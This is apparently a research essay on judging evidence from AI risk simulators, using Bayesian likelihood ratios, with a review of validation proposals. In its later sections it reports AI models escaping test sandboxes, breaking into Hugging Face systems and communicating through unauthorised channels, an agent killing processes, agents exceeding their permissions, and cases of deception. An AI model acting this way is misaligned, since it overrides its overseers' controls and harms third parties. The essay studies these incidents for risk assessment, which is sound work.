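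Nothing inside a simulator can show whether it resembles the world, so somebody has to compare it with real-world outcomes. The NOAA checklist for weather simulations meets this criterion because it requires checks against real weather. Neither of the two AI frameworks has had such a check. A successful comparison justifies a higher value for the simulator's relevance, r. In the earlier example, raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the likelihood ratio from 1.2 to 3.2.

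### Applying the questions

The table applies the seven questions to the invented case and the two AI frameworks.

| Question | Invented case | Huang and colleagues | Ying and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The code makes high scorers fail more often | The score predicts failures in written scenarios | Agents exceed their permissions more often when their records omit the rules |
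| Built-in results | The correlation | The multiplicative form of the outcome | Zero failures in 600 runs, and figures that depend on them |
| Could it fail? | No | Yes, but with no stated minimum correlation | Yes, with a standard set beforehand for ten tasks |
| Builder and overlap | Same team, complete overlap | Same team, and every scenario combines parts of the framework | Same team, and the tasks vary the framework's own three conditions |
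| Rivals | None tested | Some evidence against capability alone, but not against obedience or a single factor | Restoring the rules shows that the task and tools alone did not cause the failures |
| Changes to the simulator | Survives if the failure rule stays | Positive in all four groups of scenarios, but nobody removed the steering text | Appears in all five models and all ten later tasks, at very different rates |
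| Outside outcomes | None | None | None |

The next table estimates how far each result should move a reader who starts with a belief of 0.3.

| Study | Claim | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Real agents with higher scores fail more often | 1 | 0.30 |
| Huang and colleagues | Models with higher scores fail more often in scenarios like these | About 16 | 0.87 |
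| Huang and colleagues | The score ranks real systems by their risk of loss of control | About 1.3 | 0.35 |
| Ying and colleagues | Omitting the rules makes agents exceed their permissions in tasks like these | About 1,000 | Over 0.99 |
| Ying and colleagues | Omitting the rules makes agents in real use exceed their permissions more often | About 3 | 0.56 |

The two large ratios come from the reported data. To get 16, we can count each of the eight developers as one observation and treat every positive correlation as equally likely beforehand. A correlation of 0.84 is then about 16 times as probable as it would be if scores and failures were unrelated. This only tests whether the score is related to failures at all, so it doesn't show that all three factors matter. The ratio of 1,000 comes from the ten later tasks, in all of which omitting the rules increased failures. If the rules made no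 difference, the chance of this would be at most 1 in 1,024.

The ratios for real systems depend on judgement, and readers can substitute their own numbers. For the loss-of-control score, I assume a 0.3 chance that the scenarios resemble real conditions if the score is right about the world and a 0.2 chance if it is wrong. In relevant scenarios, a correct score passes with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. In irrelevant ones, either passes with probability 0.6, because obedience alone could produce the correlation. The ratio is:

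(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.66/0.52 ≈ 1.3

I think FORGE-BENCH is more likely to be relevant, because real software also shortens agents' records and could drop the same kind of rule. I put the chance at 0.7 if the claim about real agents is true and 0.5 if it is false. Suppose that in a relevant environment the test passes with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, and that in an irrelevant environment it passes with probability 0.5 either way. A pass is then about three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

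Neither study should change anyone's estimate of how often real agents fail. Ying and colleagues say the pooled rates from their main experiment "are not deployment rates".

### How existing rules compare

In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes that institutions simulate an AI system's way of making decisions across many possible futures and permit it only if the estimated chance of breaking a constraint and the average loss in the worst cases both stay below set limits. Researchers would have to report the simulator's assumptions, what they calibrated it against and how sensitive the results are to its settings. If the calibration is weak, Duffey says, readers should treat the results as "bounds under stated assumptions" and not as real-world frequencies.

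Duffey gives an example that compares an aggressive decision rule with a cautious one over 20 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance that conditions turn permanently bad. The average results are nearly the same, but the aggressive rule leads to an unacceptable loss in 7.8 per cent of runs, compared with 2.0 per cent for the cautious one. With 200,000 runs for each rule, the confidence interval for the aggressive one is narrow, at 7.7 to 7.9 per cent. But the 7.8 per cent can be calculated from the assumptions without a simulation, because the aggressive rule causes an unacceptable loss whenever conditions turn bad in the first four steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴.

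The aggressive rule's figure falls to 3.9 per cent if the real chance at each step is 1 per cent, and rises to 18.5 per cent if it is 5 per cent. An institution with a limit of 5 per cent would accept the rule in the first case and reject it in the second. The 7.8 per cent figure is an upper bound only if we know that the chance at each step is no more than 2 per cent. Without that knowledge, it is an estimate that depends on the simulation's assumptions, as are the results of many weakly calibrated simulations. A comparison can be more robust than a rate, since the aggressive rule is riskier than the cautious one for any chance between 0 and 100 per cent.

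Duffey also distinguishes searching for failures from estimating how common they are, to avoid confusing "failures were found" with "failures are likely". This helps anyone who writes scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. But the calibration rules do not cover who wrote the simulator, so the invented team could follow them and its test would be just as circular.

According to Ziosi and colleagues, IEC 31010, an older international standard on assessing risk, calls for independent review of risk analyses and highlights comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. They report little agreement on how outside assessors should examine advanced AI systems or how much access those assessors need. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Developers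 would update the risk models as incidents and test results came in. They also warn against treating capability scores, which are inputs to a risk model, as measures of risk.

Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) propose in *CIRCLE* to base validation on what happens when people use AI in realistic conditions. In their example, a school worries that teachers and students will rely too much on a chatbot. Evaluators turn this worry into observable signs, such as changes in how carefully people review the chatbot's answers, then test for them in context and continue monitoring. This approach suits common harms that people can safely observe, but it is expensive, and Schwartz and colleagues say many individual teams may be unable to carry it out.

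*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), is the closest precedent for grading evidence about loss of control. They rated 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 on whether each test measured the intended property, covered its full scope and would generalise to real use. They called a study "speculative" if its rating was insufficient on any of the three, however well it rated on the others.

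Uuk and colleagues judged six of eight dangerous properties "weakly plausible", including strategic deception and self-preservation. Stricter ratings would have lowered all six except strategic deception to "speculative". The labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence, not probabilities, so readers cannot use them directly in Bayes' rule. None of the studies rated highly on whether their findings generalise to real use.

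### When there are no catastrophes to test against

The strongest objection to the seven questions is that, for catastrophes, they require evidence nobody can responsibly collect. Uuk and colleagues warn that studies of the most dangerous properties, if done responsibly, may never generalise well to real use. If regulators discarded every study without outside outcomes, they might have no evidence left about the worst risks, and might treat those risks as less serious than smaller, better-documented harms.

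Applying these questions does not mean discarding such studies. Only built-in results must have a ratio of 1, and even that does not weaken the theoretical reasons for taking a danger seriously. Uuk and colleagues similarly say that weak experimental evidence does not disprove the theoretical arguments, and they recommend that regulators expect different evidence for different types of risk. That is sensible when deciding how much evidence to require before acting, but it does not make a particular experiment more informative.

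A test can also support a more modest claim. Katzav argues that assessments of climate models should usually aim to show that a scenario is a real possibility and, in part, how remote that possibility is. He thinks that attempts to confirm claims about the actual climate typically demand too much or risk being unreliable, and that Bayesian theories don't explain how scientists should assess models.

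His first point is useful for AI because one case can prove that something is possible. In a scenario by Huang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ran short of memory while working on a data file and killed competing processes to free some. The instructions had presented this behavior as normal, so the case shows only that the model can do this under such instructions, but it still refutes the view that the model would always refuse. A simulator whose code generates every failure can show that a set of assumptions is consistent, but not that any real system could behave that way.

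Katzav's criticism of Bayesian theories is less convincing here. If a system could not do something, the probability of observing it do so would be zero, so Bayes' rule easily explains why one genuine case is decisive. But many harms are possible, and regulators have limited resources. To set priorities, they need some idea of how likely each harm is, and an existence proof provides little information about that.

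Researchers can learn more by testing the intermediate steps that lead to a catastrophe, some of which happen without causing one. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the models as operating under reduced safeguards and communicating through unauthorised channels.

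Bouke uses figures from OpenAI's technical report on the incident to examine one step in his model. No model had ever correctly answered 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that models discussed on a message board came from those 198. For each task, discussion was therefore about 47 times as likely if no model had solved it:

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

This fits the idea that agents are more likely to exceed their limits when they cannot finish a task within them. But the evidence is weak, because difficult tasks give models more to discuss anyway and Bouke already had the figures when he applied his model. A stronger test would be to predict the pattern in the next incident.

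Testing steps separately does not give a reliable probability for the whole chain. If each of four step estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 16. The steps may also depend on one another. For example, an operator who neglects an agent's instructions may also be slow to notice its mistakes.

Near misses are another source of outside outcomes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a public list of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. The list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to hold independently led investigations whenever agents cause serious incidents.

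Epidemiologists have a method for learning from cases when nobody knows how many people were at risk. In a case-control study, they compare people who have a disease with similar people who do not, and ask how many in each group had a suspected cause. Investigators could do the same with AI incidents. Suppose software had removed a relevant prohibition from the agent's record in 40 per cent of incidents, but in only 5 per cent of comparable sessions without one. The odds of a missing rule would be about 13 times as high in the incidents:

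(0.40/0.60) / (0.05/0.95) ≈ 13

Comparing the risk model with real incidents would provide much better evidence about real agents than another thousand runs of FORGE-BENCH. Companies would have to keep and share detailed logs, and the comparison would be biased if they were more likely to report incidents with an obvious technical cause.

### The cost of ignoring a true warning

A warning can justify action even when the evidence for it is weak. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss if the warning is right. It is worth buying whenever the probability that the warning is right exceeds 0.05. A reader who puts that probability at 0.3 should buy the safeguard whether or not a simulation has raised the estimate to 0.35, so authors do not need to exaggerate a validation to argue for precautions. Uuk and colleagues also reject inaction, and recommend sustained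 investment in better evaluations rather than dismissal or short-term alarm.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that before the breach, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. Those signs came from real models escaping real controls, so they would have carried considerable weight under the seven questions. The incident is a good reason to act on near misses, but not to trust a simulator whose authors decided in advance what would go wrong.

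The case for precaution also becomes weaker when people use a framework to rank systems. A ranking identifies some systems as relatively safe, and a regulator with few inspectors may examine those less closely. If the ranking is wrong, the regulator could miss the most dangerous systems. A weak validation may be enough to justify inspecting a system with a high risk score more closely, but relaxing oversight of one with a low score requires much better evidence.
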